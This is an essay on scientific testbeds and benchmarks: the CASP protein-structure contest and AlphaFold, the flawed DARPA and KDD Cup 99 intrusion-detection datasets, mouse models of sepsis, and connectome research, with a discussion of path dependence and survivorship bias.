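The Protein Data Bank, a free public archive of structures that laboratories have solved, opened in 1971. Users now download about 10 million of its files a day, according to *As the Protein Data Bank Thrives, Its Funding Is Renewed*, an announcement from Rutgers, which houses the US branch.

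The archive gave researchers plenty of examples but no fair way to test their methods. Anyone who develops a method on proteins with known structures can unintentionally adjust it until it gives the right answers. In 1994 John Moult, Krzysztof Fidelis and others started the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years that uses only structures not yet public.

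A round starts when laboratories that have solved a protein structure, or soon will, give the organisers the sequence before publishing the structure. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17 call for targets*, for the 2026 round, requires them to keep the structure out of papers, preprints, conference material and the archive until the predictions are in. In return, they can co-author papers in a special journal issue. The laboratories could submit the structure as late as 1 September, the day after the prediction season ended, so even the organisers did not need to have it while teams were making their predictions.

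The organisers publish only the sequence. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* reports that teams then have three weeks to submit predictions, and that the targets are on average harder than a recent structure picked at random from the archive. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that 110 groups submitted more than 128,000 predictions for 101 targets in 2024.

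Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes this evaluation as blind too. Under the rules in the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17* (2026), assessors cannot compete in the parts of the contest they judge. They may introduce new measures, but where possible they also apply those from the previous round to show the effect of the change. Teams that don't describe their methods in writing get no recognition and no talk at the closing conference.

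#### The GDT score

The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. A program lays the predicted structure over the real one as closely as it can and looks at one carbon atom in each residue, which is the biochemists' word for an amino acid in a chain. It finds the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1 ångström of their true position, then does the same for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

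GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

If 40% of the residues are within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and 95% within 8, the score is (40 + 60 + 80 + 95) / 4 = 68.75. Largely random models score around 20, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*.

An older measure, the root mean square deviation, is the square root of the average squared error in atom positions. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 residues exactly right but puts a loose tail of ten residues 30 ångströms from where it belongs. With the 90 correct residues lined up with the true structure, its deviation is about 9.5 ångströms, the same as for a model that misplaces every residue by that distance. The first model has a GDT of 90 and the second has a GDT of zero, so GDT reflects their usefulness much better.

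### A long plateau and two jumps

In the early rounds, programs succeeded mostly by finding a related protein in the archive and using its structure as a template. Even a distant relative could be used, because related proteins keep nearly the same shape after their sequences have become very different. Better search tools steadily improved the results for proteins of moderate difficulty. Calculations from physics worked for some small proteins but not for larger ones.

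Proteins without a known relative remained too hard to predict until 2016, according to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*. PDB-101's *Celebrating 55 Years of the PDB* says the average score was around 20% "for decades", which is no better than random. That figure probably describes the hardest targets, because programs with a template did much better.

Researchers made progress by using evidence from evolution. If two residues touch, a mutation in one can spoil the fit, and a matching mutation in the other can restore it, so such pairs tend to change together over millions of years. By comparing the sequences of many related proteins, a program can guess which residues are close together, even if nobody has solved the structure of any of those proteins.

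In 2018 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, entered a neural network called AlphaFold in CASP. It used these comparisons to predict the distances between residues, then built a shape to match. *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction* puts its training set at roughly 29,000 proteins. CASP ranks groups by adding up their z-scores, which measure how far a prediction is above the average for that target. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that AlphaFold's total on the hardest targets was 52.8 and the next group's was 36.6.

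AlphaFold2, a new design, won the 2020 round by a much wider margin. Its z-score was two to three times that of the groups behind it, depending on the type of target, according to *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement*. The median GDT of the best prediction for each target was above 90. By then the archive held more than 150,000 structures, about five times as many as the first AlphaFold's training set, but the two counts aren't directly comparable because the archive contains many versions of the same protein.

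#### How much the contest contributed

Sosnick (2023) lists three things that made protein structure attractive for AI: a massive search problem, over 100,000 structures to train on, and a measure of success that was easy to calculate. The contest supplied only the measure, but that helped attract DeepMind. Moult told Scientific American (*DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*) that the company picked a problem where it could show "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded.

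In 2022, CASP added RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds into shapes. In the 2024 round, which had 42 RNA targets, deep learning did no better than older methods, and almost every prediction was poor unless the archive held a related structure. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is a shortage of training data, since the archive released just 116 RNA-only structures that year. RNA had the same kind of blind test as proteins, and many of the same groups competed, but it had no comparable archive. RNA may also be harder to predict because different forces hold it together, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it suggests that the archive did more than the contest to make AlphaFold possible, though the contest made AlphaFold's success hard to dispute.

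### Why the targets have to be new

A team can tune its program on every protein from earlier rounds, but this helps in the next round only if the changes also work on structures the team has never seen. ImageNet lacked this safeguard because its public test set was fixed.

Old targets are a problem when testing general-purpose AI models, because structures from the early CASP rounds have been public for decades and the models may have memorised them. Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, describes a benchmark on which such models beat the best automated methods of those rounds under the same conditions. Ouyang tested one model with stricter controls for memorisation and concluded that it was mostly remembering. Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, found that AI agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could search databases of known sequences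 and structures, and much worse when they could not.

New targets don't remove every bias. The contest covers only molecules whose structures a laboratory has managed to solve, and teams can still aim for a high GDT while neglecting details that matter to a drug designer.

The design also depends on a steady supply of correct answers that other people find independently. CASP obtained 1,300 targets over its first sixteen rounds. For the 2024 round, *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* counts 103 structures, 46 of them from the United States, offered by 56 groups in 15 countries. These groups solved the structures for their own research and had no stake in which program won. AI safety has no comparable supply. No outside laboratory routinely determines, for its own purposes, whether a particular model is deceptive.

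Even the experimental structures used as answers contain errors. In 2024 some predictions were good enough for an assessor to suggest improvements to three of these structures, much as scientists eventually used thermometers to find faults in the fixed points used to mark them.

### Prediction without a theory of folding

AlphaFold predicts a protein chain's final structure but doesn't explain how the chain folds into it. One can object that the field now has excellent predictions but still lacks the theory it set out to find. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) describes the breakthrough as "kindling deep questions about why we do science".

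Many biologists wanted to know a protein's shape rather than how it folded. DeepMind has released more than 200 million predicted structures, and researchers have used them in work on a malaria vaccine and hardier crops. AlphaFold's designers also relied on what biologists already knew, including that sequence largely determines shape, that related proteins fold alike and that touching residues evolve together.

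A theory can also show when to trust a prediction, and AlphaFold's estimates of its own accuracy partly do this too. In 2024 the organisers gave teams about 8,040 models of each protein and asked them to pick the best. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, the models chosen using AlphaFold2's own estimates typically scored about 0.02 below the best one available, compared with about 0.05 below for the best independent methods.

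This reply works less well where the archive has few examples, or where shape is only part of the question. Anfinsen assumed that each sequence has one working shape, but many proteins switch between several. The 2024 round had ten targets with more than one shape, and the assessors counted five partial successes. Only one of these included an accurate prediction of a previously unknown shape.

Teams also tried to rank possible drug molecules by how strongly they bind to a protein. The rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.42, which, if there are no ties, means they put about 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The rankings did not improve after the organisers gave the teams the true structures, so knowing the structure was evidently not enough to predict how strongly a molecule would bind.

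Older physics-based methods have started to return in these harder areas. The most successful groups on RNA and on immune complexes, in which an antibody binds its target, combined these methods with deep learning. Kryshtafovych and colleagues caution that it is unclear how much the physics contributed to the success with immune complexes.

### The 2024 and 2026 rounds

Scores for single proteins hardly rose in 2024, probably because most predictions already matched the experiments as closely as experimental error allows. Predictions of protein complexes had improved greatly in 2022, but *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* still calls the task an unsolved challenge and reports that the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the targets to high accuracy.

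For 2026 the organisers focused on areas where deep learning was failing, including immune complexes, RNA and proteins with several shapes. As a rule of thumb, they considered a structure probably too easy if AlphaFold3, the 2024 version, could predict it well. This keeps the test informative but makes suitable targets harder to find. Interest remained high, with 269 registered groups listed in the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17 in numbers*.

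The results came out at a conference in Rome at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a joint team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their results. First place does not show that the plateau is over, because a team can win with a poor prediction if everyone else's is worse.

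In the summer of 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had dissolved its AlphaFold team. Moult was not surprised, because the company had met the goal it set itself, but he told *Scientific American* that "a whole string" of related problems remained. A clear test can attract a strong team, but the team may leave once it passes the test.

### What the test costs

Reports in 2025 said that CASP's US public funding had lapsed. NIH's grant record, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, is consistent with this, listing an award of $638,990 for the 2024 fiscal year and a project period that ended on 31 May 2025, between two rounds. The end date doesn't prove that the funding stopped, because NIH could have renewed the grant later. CASP's website still named an NIH institute as its sponsor in 2026, but such a notice can stay up after a grant has ended. The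 2026 round went ahead, whether or not the funding had lapsed.

The archive's funding has been more secure. Rutgers announced that the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy and three NIH institutes would provide $49.4 million for the US branch through 2028, an increase on earlier support. Millions of people use the archive, whereas few outside the field would immediately notice if a contest missed a round.

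CASP is cheap to run because others pay to determine the protein structures it uses as answers. At a common rough estimate of $100,000 per structure, the 101 targets of the 2024 round cost about $10 million to solve, roughly eight times what the grant would pay over two years at its 2024 rate. The laboratories would have solved most of those structures anyway. In a field without such laboratories, the funder of a blind test would also have to pay for the answers.

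## Two flawed testbeds that stayed in use

When no outside laboratory supplies the answers for a test, the organisers can stage the events themselves. In 1998 DARPA funded a test of this kind for programs that detect computer break-ins. The organisers launched the attacks, so they knew when each one happened, but they also had to invent the ordinary traffic around them. Within five years critics had shown that this traffic was unrealistic. Researchers were still publishing papers based on it more than twenty years later.

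Medical researchers have a similar problem with mice. They use them to study sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, although treatments that save mice have repeatedly failed in people. In this case, researchers still disagree about how bad the testbed is.

### Simulated traffic for an imaginary air base

An intrusion detection system monitors a computer or network and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, describes the 1998 test of these systems that they ran at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They modelled it on DARPA's speech recognition contests and hoped it would play the same role in their field.

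Speech researchers could pay people to read sentences aloud, but nobody could hand out recordings of a real office network. The recordings would have contained private messages, and removing the private information would have meant checking every email and file transfer. Live attacks could also have damaged the network. The laboratory therefore built a small network that imitated traffic between an Air Force base and the internet. Programs imitated secretaries, programmers and managers sending mail, browsing the web and editing documents. Modified software made a few machines look like thousands. Some of the emails were random text with the same frequencies of words and word pairs as about 10,000 real messages.

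Lippmann and his team launched more than 300 attacks of 38 types, each of which took between a week and a month to develop. Six research groups received seven weeks of traffic with the attacks labelled, then two weeks without labels. At ten false alarms a day, the best systems detected 63% to 93% of attacks of types seen in training, depending on the category, but missed roughly half of the new types. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes a second round a year later, with eight participating sites and 58 types of attack.

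The 1998 recordings reached a much larger audience after researchers led by Salvatore Stolfo converted them into a table for KDD Cup 99, a data-mining competition. Each row describes one connection between two computers and labels it as normal or as a particular type of attack. Each row has 41 features, such as the number of failed logins, according to *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues, 2009). Anyone with a machine learning program could use the table without knowing much about networks.

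### What was wrong with the traffic

John McHugh published the first detailed critique, *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, in 2000. He called the evaluation the only large-scale attempt at an objective comparison he knew of. His main objection was that Lincoln Laboratory had never shown that its synthetic traffic would set off false alarms at the same rate as real traffic.

False alarms matter so much because attacks are rare. McHugh gives the example of a system that catches every attack and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless events. If a million events include 20 attacks, the system raises 20 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only one alarm in 51 is real. A small error in the estimated false alarm rate can therefore make a useless system look practical.

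McHugh had several reasons to doubt the estimate. The simulated base had hundreds of workstations, but its traffic averaged between 9 and 51 kilobits per second on the days he checked. A university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500. Real networks also carry a lot of malformed but harmless data, which the published descriptions of the simulation did not mention. The organisers had used similar numbers of each broad kind of attack, although scans for weak points are by far the most common in practice. McHugh found no sign of a pilot study, and thought many of the faults might not have occurred if one had been funded.

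He did not show that these faults had changed the results. Mahoney and Chan (2003) showed this in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* by building a detector that they said "could not possibly work". It checked one byte, a number from 0 to 255, in the first packet of each incoming connection, and raised an alarm if that value had not appeared in the attack-free training traffic.

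The best version of the detector checked the third of the four numbers in the sender's internet address and detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%), with 43 false alarms. The four best systems in the 1999 evaluation had detected 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed to find, with up to 100 false alarms allowed. When Mahoney and Chan mixed in traffic from a real university server, the same detector found no attacks.

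It had worked because the simulated base had so few visitors that almost any new address belonged to an attacker. On a public web server, new addresses are normal. Mahoney and Chan found the same lack of variety elsewhere:

| Number of different values | Simulated traffic | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses of outside computers opening connections | 29 | 24,924 |
| Time-to-live values | 9 | 177 |
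| TCP window sizes | 7 | 523 |
| Web browsers and similar programs | 5 | 807 |

The real sample was about four or five times as large, but this explains little of the difference. Half of the 29 addresses in the simulated traffic appeared in its first 0.1%, whereas new ones kept appearing throughout the real traffic.

Attack traffic also differed in its time-to-live value, or TTL, a counter that each router reduces by one so that lost packets eventually expire. Many hostile packets had a TTL one lower than the background traffic, probably because the laboratory had generated attacks and normal traffic on different machines. A program that learned this difference could appear to recognise attacks when it had only learned how the laboratory had set up its network.

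### Duplicate records

The KDD Cup table does not include addresses or TTL values, so Tavallaee and colleagues conclude that it avoided these clues. Its fault was instead that it gave each request its own row, even when an attack flooded a computer with identical requests.

| | Records | Distinct records | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set, attacks | 3,925,650 | 262,178 | 93% |
| Training set, normal | 972,781 | 812,814 | 16% |
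| Test set, attacks | 250,436 | 29,378 | 88% |
| Test set, normal | 60,591 | 47,911 | 21% |

Duplicate records can inflate a detector's accuracy and reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose 91 of the 100 records in a test set are copies of one flood record, and the other nine are all different. Detector A detects the flood and three of the other nine, so it scores 94%. Detector B misses the flood but detects all nine others, so it scores 9%. If each distinct record counts once, A scores four out of ten and B scores nine out of ten.

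Something similar happened to a support vector machine. Tavallaee and colleagues found that it scored only 65% on the original test set, well below the other methods, largely because it misclassified one very common record. When they reduced that record to a single copy, the support vector machine's score rose and every other method's score fell.

Many researchers also drew both their training and test records at random from the training set. It held so many copies that a program had often been trained on the exact record it was tested on, and even simple methods got about 98% right. Tavallaee and colleagues trained seven standard methods three times each, and all 21 resulting programs classified 98% of the training set and about 86% of the test set correctly. The remaining records left little room for a good method to outperform a mediocre one.

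Tavallaee and colleagues released a corrected version, NSL-KDD, without the duplicates and with a larger share of difficult records. They could not correct the underlying simulated traffic, and said the new version still had some of the problems McHugh had described. They recommended it anyway because public alternatives were scarce.

### How long researchers kept using it

*A review of KDD99 dataset usage in intrusion detection and machine learning* covers 149 journal articles from 2010 to 2015, all published after the duplicates were known, and describes KDD Cup 99 as the field's de facto standard. *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* (2024) cites a survey of 39 studies from 2017 to 2020. Of those studies, 66% used KDD Cup 99 or its corrected version, NSL-KDD, and 46% used the uncorrected original. In *Meta-Analysis and Systematic Review for Anomaly Network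 Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), the two versions account for 54% of dataset use.

Leading security conferences largely stopped using KDD Cup 99 and NSL-KDD sooner than the rest of the field. In *Network Intrusion Datasets*, Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) examined 45 papers that appeared at these conferences between 2020 and 2023. Only three used NSL-KDD and one used KDD Cup 99, which they attribute partly to stricter reviewing. Elsewhere, *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) still lists NSL-KDD among the three most common datasets, but its use may be declining. In *Few-Shot Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), a review of methods that learn from few examples, only one study used NSL-KDD, while eleven used the newer CIC-IDS2017.

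It is hard to say how much the old data held the field back. Tavallaee and colleagues point out that few commercial products used the methods that earned near-perfect scores in papers. But companies had other reasons to be cautious, including false alarms and differences between networks. Some of the original participants told McHugh that the evaluation had driven much of their progress, while others said that up to half their effort had gone into tasks that helped them little or not at all.

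### The replacements had flaws too

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity designed CIC-IDS2017 to avoid the faults of older datasets, and many researchers assumed it had succeeded. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen went back to the raw recordings in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021). When two computers end a connection normally, each sends a closing signal. The institute's software treated the first signal as the end and recorded whatever followed as a separate connection. These meaningless leftovers made up about 26% of the dataset. They carried the same label as the original connection, so some were labelled as attacks. One of the simulated attacks did not work because the tool signalled the server to close connections that were supposed to stay open. Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the data.

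They published the corrected version, but most of the papers using CIC-IDS2017 in Goldschmidt and Chudá's sample used the original, with its known errors. CIC-IDS2017 was the most popular public dataset in the sample, used in 29% of the papers. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) uses the corrected release, but exact duplicates and identical records with conflicting labels still had to be removed.

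*Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) found questionable design choices in all seven newer datasets it examined. In one of them, UNSW-NB15, a program can separate attacks from normal traffic with 98% accuracy using only the time-to-live (TTL) value and the network protocol. Mahoney and Chan had published the TTL problem twelve years before UNSW-NB15 came out. In CIC-IDS2017, all the attacks meant to overwhelm a web server requested the same page, so the replies were nearly all the same size. Flood and colleagues matched the performance of a neural network that used 100 inputs per connection with a much simpler program that used three. The neural network may be better on real traffic, but this test can't show whether it is.

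The repeated mistakes suggest that carelessness in 1998 was not the only problem. People who label photographs can recognise a cat, but even experts often can't tell whether a piece of network traffic is malicious, and the answer can differ between networks. Researchers who simulate traffic know the correct labels, but the traffic is less realistic. A program can then score well by detecting signs of the simulation instead of attacks, and its designers may mistake the score for progress.

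### Mice as models of sepsis

Sepsis researchers often infect a mouse by tying off and puncturing part of its gut so that bacteria leak out. A simpler method is to inject endotoxin, a substance from the outer wall of some bacteria. The mice are usually young, healthy and genetically almost identical, while people with sepsis are often old, have other illnesses and receive antibiotics and intensive care. Mice also tolerate doses of endotoxin thousands of times larger than those that make people severely ill.

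In 2013 Junhee Seok and colleagues published *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases*. They measured changes in gene activity in the blood of people with serious burns or injuries, and of volunteers given a small dose of endotoxin, and compared them with changes in the corresponding genes in mice with similar conditions. Burns and injuries had very similar effects on human gene activity, but the mouse responses explained no more than about 10% of the variation in the human ones. Seok and colleagues described the match between mice and humans as close to random.

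Two years later, Keizo Takao and Tsuyoshi Miyakawa reanalysed the same data in a paper whose title replaced "poorly" with "greatly". They reported rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.68 and found that 77% to 93% of genes changed in the same direction in both species.

#### Which genes to count

Seok and colleagues had included every gene that changed significantly in people, whether or not it changed in mice. Takao and Miyakawa included only genes that changed significantly in both.

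Suppose 100 genes change in patients. In mice, 20 of them also change clearly, 18 in the same direction as in people. The other 80 hardly respond in mice. Their small random fluctuations match the human direction half the time, which adds 40 matches. Both the 2013 and 2015 methods calculate agreement correctly, but they count different genes. The 2013 method counts all 100, of which 58 agree, not much better than a coin toss. The 2015 method counts only the 20 that change clearly in mice, of which 18 agree, or 90%.

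If the responses in the two species were unrelated, about half of the genes selected for responding in both would change in opposite directions. The agreement Takao and Miyakawa found therefore does reflect a shared response. But they needed the human data to choose their genes, and a researcher using mice to learn about people doesn't have those data yet.

That researcher starts from the genes that change in mice. Suppose 40 more genes change in mice but not in people. The researcher then sees 60 changes, of which only 18, or 30%, correctly predict what happens in patients. Neither paper's headline figure measures this proportion. Seok and colleagues show that mice miss much of the human response, and Takao and Miyakawa show that the shared part is real. A mouse could be a good model for a drug that acts on the shared part and a poor one for most others.

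Seok's team replied that the 2015 selection left out the genes on which the species differ. Other immunologists objected to the original comparison because it used one strain of mouse and compared human and mouse samples from different stages of illness. Mouse blood also contains a much smaller share of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, so some of the differences may reflect the mix of cells rather than how each cell responds.

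#### The failed trials

Seok and colleagues wrote that nearly 150 clinical trials had tested drugs to block the inflammatory response in critically ill patients, and that all had failed. One family of drugs blocked TNF, a protein that helps drive inflammation. Blocking TNF could save mice from endotoxin, but in a 1996 trial of one such drug, about half the patients on the higher doses died, compared with 30% on placebo. A later trial with almost 2,000 patients tested eritoran, which blocks the body's sensor for endotoxin. Within 28 days, 28% of patients on the drug had died, compared with 27% on placebo. Regulators did approve one sepsis drug, Xigris, in 2001, but its maker withdrew it ten years later after a new trial found no benefit.

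Mice may not be the only cause of these failures. Researchers often treat mice before or soon after infection starts, while patients may reach hospital days later. Sepsis also covers many different infections and immune states, so a drug that helps some patients may harm others in the same trial.

In 2019 Stephan Rosshart and colleagues transferred embryos of laboratory mice into wild mice. The young, called "wildlings", had laboratory genes but the microbes of wild mice. Blocking TNF saved ordinary laboratory mice from endotoxin but did not save wildlings, which matched the result in patients. In this case, part of the fault lay in how clean laboratories keep their mice rather than in the species. However, the comparison covered only one treatment, and nobody has shown that wildlings predict the results of sepsis trials in general.

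Sepsis researchers have also agreed on minimum standards for animal studies, including giving the animals fluids and antibiotics as a hospital would. In 2019 the NIH institute that funds much of this work said it would favour studies using samples from patients and give some kinds of rodent work low priority. Mice remain the usual starting point because researchers cannot deliberately give people sepsis and cannot reproduce organ failure with cells in a dish.

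### How a testbed becomes hard to leave

A testbed gains users partly because others already use it. *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* notes that researchers still use the classic datasets to compare new systems with earlier ones, even though the data may no longer reflect real traffic. A group that moves to better data has to rerun other groups' methods on it or publish a score that readers can't compare with earlier results. Similarly, a sepsis laboratory that changes its strain of mouse can no longer compare its results directly with its own earlier work.

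Researchers then build tools and skills around the standard. The KDD Cup table came with its features already calculated, so students could apply a learning method without looking at a packet. Sepsis laboratories have breeding colonies, genetically modified strains, and staff who can do the gut operation. Tools can also carry a fault into the next testbed. Several newer intrusion datasets use the same software that split connections in CIC-IDS2017, and Engelen and colleagues found the fault again in the institute's 2018 dataset.

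Reviewers may come to expect the familiar test and see a paper without it as incomplete. This step has less direct evidence than the others, and reviewers can also discourage the test's use, as seems to have happened at the security conferences. Drug developers face a stricter form of this expectation, because regulators have traditionally required animal results before a trial in people.

Finally, replacing a testbed takes time and money, and most of the benefit goes to others. Lincoln Laboratory needed up to a month to build a single attack, and McHugh asked for continuing funds to keep data and attacks up to date. A researcher with a new detection method can get a paper from a few days' work with an old dataset. Easy repairs like NSL-KDD are useful, but they can also keep a testbed in use without fixing its main fault.

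Each step makes the next more likely, and people can take every step without thinking the testbed is good. Clinical laboratories kept using an old version of the reference genome for similar reasons, and climate researchers kept using the RCP8.5 scenario after many doubted it.

#### Path dependence

Economists call a process path-dependent when early and possibly accidental choices shape where it ends up. Paul David made the idea well known in 1985 with the QWERTY keyboard. He argued that typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew them, so that a better layout could not break in. In 1989 W. Brian Arthur published a mathematical model of competing technologies that become more valuable as more people adopt them. In a simple version, each new user compares

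*q* + *rn*

for the two options, where *q* is how good the option is in itself, *n* is the number of people already using it and *r* is the value of each of those users to a newcomer.

Suppose an old dataset has a quality of 2 and a new one has a quality of 5, and each earlier paper on a dataset adds 0.1 to its value by providing a comparison. With 50 papers on the old dataset and three on the new, the old one is worth 2 + 5 = 7 and the new one 5 + 0.3 = 5.3. The next group therefore chooses the old dataset, which makes it more attractive to later groups. If all 53 papers had used the new dataset, it would be worth 5 + 5.3 = 10.3. Everyone would be better off if all the groups switched together, but no single group has a reason to switch first.

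Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the keyboard story was largely a fable. The main evidence for the rival Dvorak layout came from a poorly controlled US Navy study, and a later government test found no advantage that would justify retraining typists. They argued more generally that an outcome is inefficient only if a better option was available and worth the cost of switching, so a choice that looks like a mistake in hindsight may have been the best one at the time.

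Much of this history is defensible, because in both fields a flawed testbed may have been better than none, provided that people did not take its scores at face value. Mahoney and Chan still used the DARPA data in 2003 because they had nothing comparable, and the repair they proposed needed real traffic, which few organisations could share. Sepsis researchers have no proven substitute for mice.

The defence is much weaker for KDD Cup 99 after 2009. NSL-KDD was free, had the same features and needed almost no new skills, yet nearly half of the 39 studies from 2017 to 2020 still used KDD Cup 99. The wish to compare results with old scores explains some of this. But for CIC-IDS2017, Goldschmidt and Chudá suspect a simpler cause, that many users had never heard of the errors or the corrected version.

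## What the cases share, and fields that took the other order

In speech recognition, computer vision, genomics, climate science, protein structure prediction, intrusion detection and sepsis research, many groups came to rely on the same test, dataset or model system before anyone could fully explain what they were studying. The table compares these fields, with years counted from the first shared contest, or from the start of the project for the genome, to the main payoff. Choosing the main payoff takes some judgement. For speech it is the fivefold fall in errors, for vision AlexNet and for proteins AlphaFold2.

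| Case | Theory beforehand | Who paid | Years to main payoff | Independent check | How the testbed changed | What researchers neglected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Rival theories | DARPA | 5 | Transcripts | New sentences each round, then harder tasks | Whether an error changed the meaning |
| ImageNet | Rival theories | University research grants | 2 | People's labels, some wrong | Fixed; outsiders later built new test sets | Explaining a program's decisions |
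| Human genome | Strong on genes, weak on common diseases | NIH, Wellcome Trust, US Department of Energy | 4 to a detailed genetic map, 13 to the sequence | Sequencing the same DNA again | New versions, which laboratories adopt slowly | Differences between people |
| Climate models | Strong physics, weak on clouds | Governments, mostly through modelling centres | No single date | Past climate, in part | A new phase every few years, with some fixed experiments | Causes of long-lasting errors |
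| Protein structure | Sequence largely determines shape | NIH for the contest, many funders for the structures | 26 | Structures from experiments | Unpublished structures every two years | How chains fold |
| Intrusion detection | Little | DARPA | None clear | Known attacks, but invented background traffic | One more round, then repairs by outsiders | False alarms on real networks |
| Mice for sepsis | Partial | NIH, drug companies | None so far | Trials in patients, slow and expensive | Standards for animal care; "wildling" mice | Age, other illnesses, microbes |

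The wait for a clear benefit ranges from two years to 26, so a shared test does not by itself determine how soon the benefit arrives. ImageNet's two years are misleading, because the kind of neural network that won had already existed for more than 20 years. The two cases without a clear benefit are the ones in which researchers had no easy way to check whether the testbed resembled what it was meant to represent.

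### How much theory came first

"Before theory" describes some of these cases badly. Genome scientists and climate modellers started with strong theory and lacked it only for parts of the problem, such as common diseases or clouds. The phrase fits speech and vision better, though those fields had too many theories rather than none. Their contests showed which programs made fewer mistakes but never settled how people recognise words or objects.

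In all the fields that advanced quickly, researchers could tell right answers from wrong ones without relying on the theory in dispute. The X-ray experiments that checked protein predictions, for example, rely heavily on theory about how X-rays scatter, but physicists had settled that theory long before. Early thermometer makers had no such check, and their work took well over a century.

Funders may therefore learn more by asking whether anyone would recognise a right answer than by asking whether a field has a theory yet. The two answers can differ. Biologists in 1990 would have recognised a correct genome sequence, but not a correct account of the causes of depression.

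### Whether the order caused the progress

People mostly write histories of projects that succeeded. This creates survivorship bias, the error of judging an approach only by its successes. Suppose 100 fields build shared tests early, another 100 don't, and 20 fields in each group advance quickly. Early testing then makes no difference, but someone who collects famous examples of it will find the 20 successes and may never hear of the other 80.

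A fair comparison needs all four numbers, and nobody has them for science as a whole. Even agreeing on what counts as one field or as quick progress would be hard. ImageNet and AlphaFold are famous because they worked. Few disappointing testbeds have a detailed history. The DARPA intrusion data has one because critics kept going back to the recordings.

Funders add to the bias by choosing fields that look ready. The 1988 genome committee wanted to delay large-scale sequencing until the methods were cheaper. DARPA began its speech contests when some laboratories already had hidden Markov models. A field that is about to advance may attract money for infrastructure and produce good results without the money having caused them.

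Cheaper computing is another possible explanation. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or about a thousandfold in 20 years. Speech programs, climate models and neural networks all benefited. Better chemistry and machines similarly made DNA sequencing cheaper, and the many sequences that resulted later supplied the evolutionary comparisons that AlphaFold used. All these fields would probably have advanced somewhat without any shared test.

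Comparing fields that had similar computers helps to separate the causes of success. Teams predicting the shapes of RNA had the same hardware and the same kind of blind test as protein teams, but they had far fewer known structures and did much worse. Intrusion-detection researchers copied the format of the speech-recognition contests and had computers at least as good, but they did not succeed to the same degree. So neither fast computers nor a contest is enough. These are only two comparisons, though, and the fields differ in other ways.

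The explanations also overlap, because some infrastructure programmes paid for the cheaper tools that might otherwise explain the progress. Part of the Human Genome Project's budget went to developing new technology, and the US Department of Energy supplied the computer time that let many climate groups join their first comparison. The evidence best supports the modest claim that shared tests sped up fields where the data and tools were nearly ready, mainly by ending arguments and spreading good methods. It gives little reason to expect the same where data and tools are missing.

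### Wiring maps of the brain

Neuroscientists also measured first, and waited much longer for results. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues in Cambridge published a nearly complete wiring map of the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. They had cut worms into thousands of thin slices, photographed them with an electron microscope and traced each nerve cell, or neuron, by hand from one photograph to the next. The worm has 302 neurons, joined by about 5,000 chemical synapses, junctions where one neuron passes a chemical signal to another.

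The map helped researchers work out some simple circuits, such as the one that makes the worm back away from a touch on the head. But forty years later nobody can predict the worm's behaviour from the map. The photographs show where neurons connect, but not how strong a connection is or whether it excites or quiets the next cell. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring alone, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they don't touch.

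#### A brain with a known answer

Missing measurements were only part of the difficulty. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a computer chip, a system that engineers already understand at every level. The chip was a version of the MOS 6502, the processor in an early Atari games console, and has 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches. Another team had removed its casing, photographed the silicon and reconstructed every connection. Their map was detailed enough to simulate the chip perfectly and run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* on the simulation.

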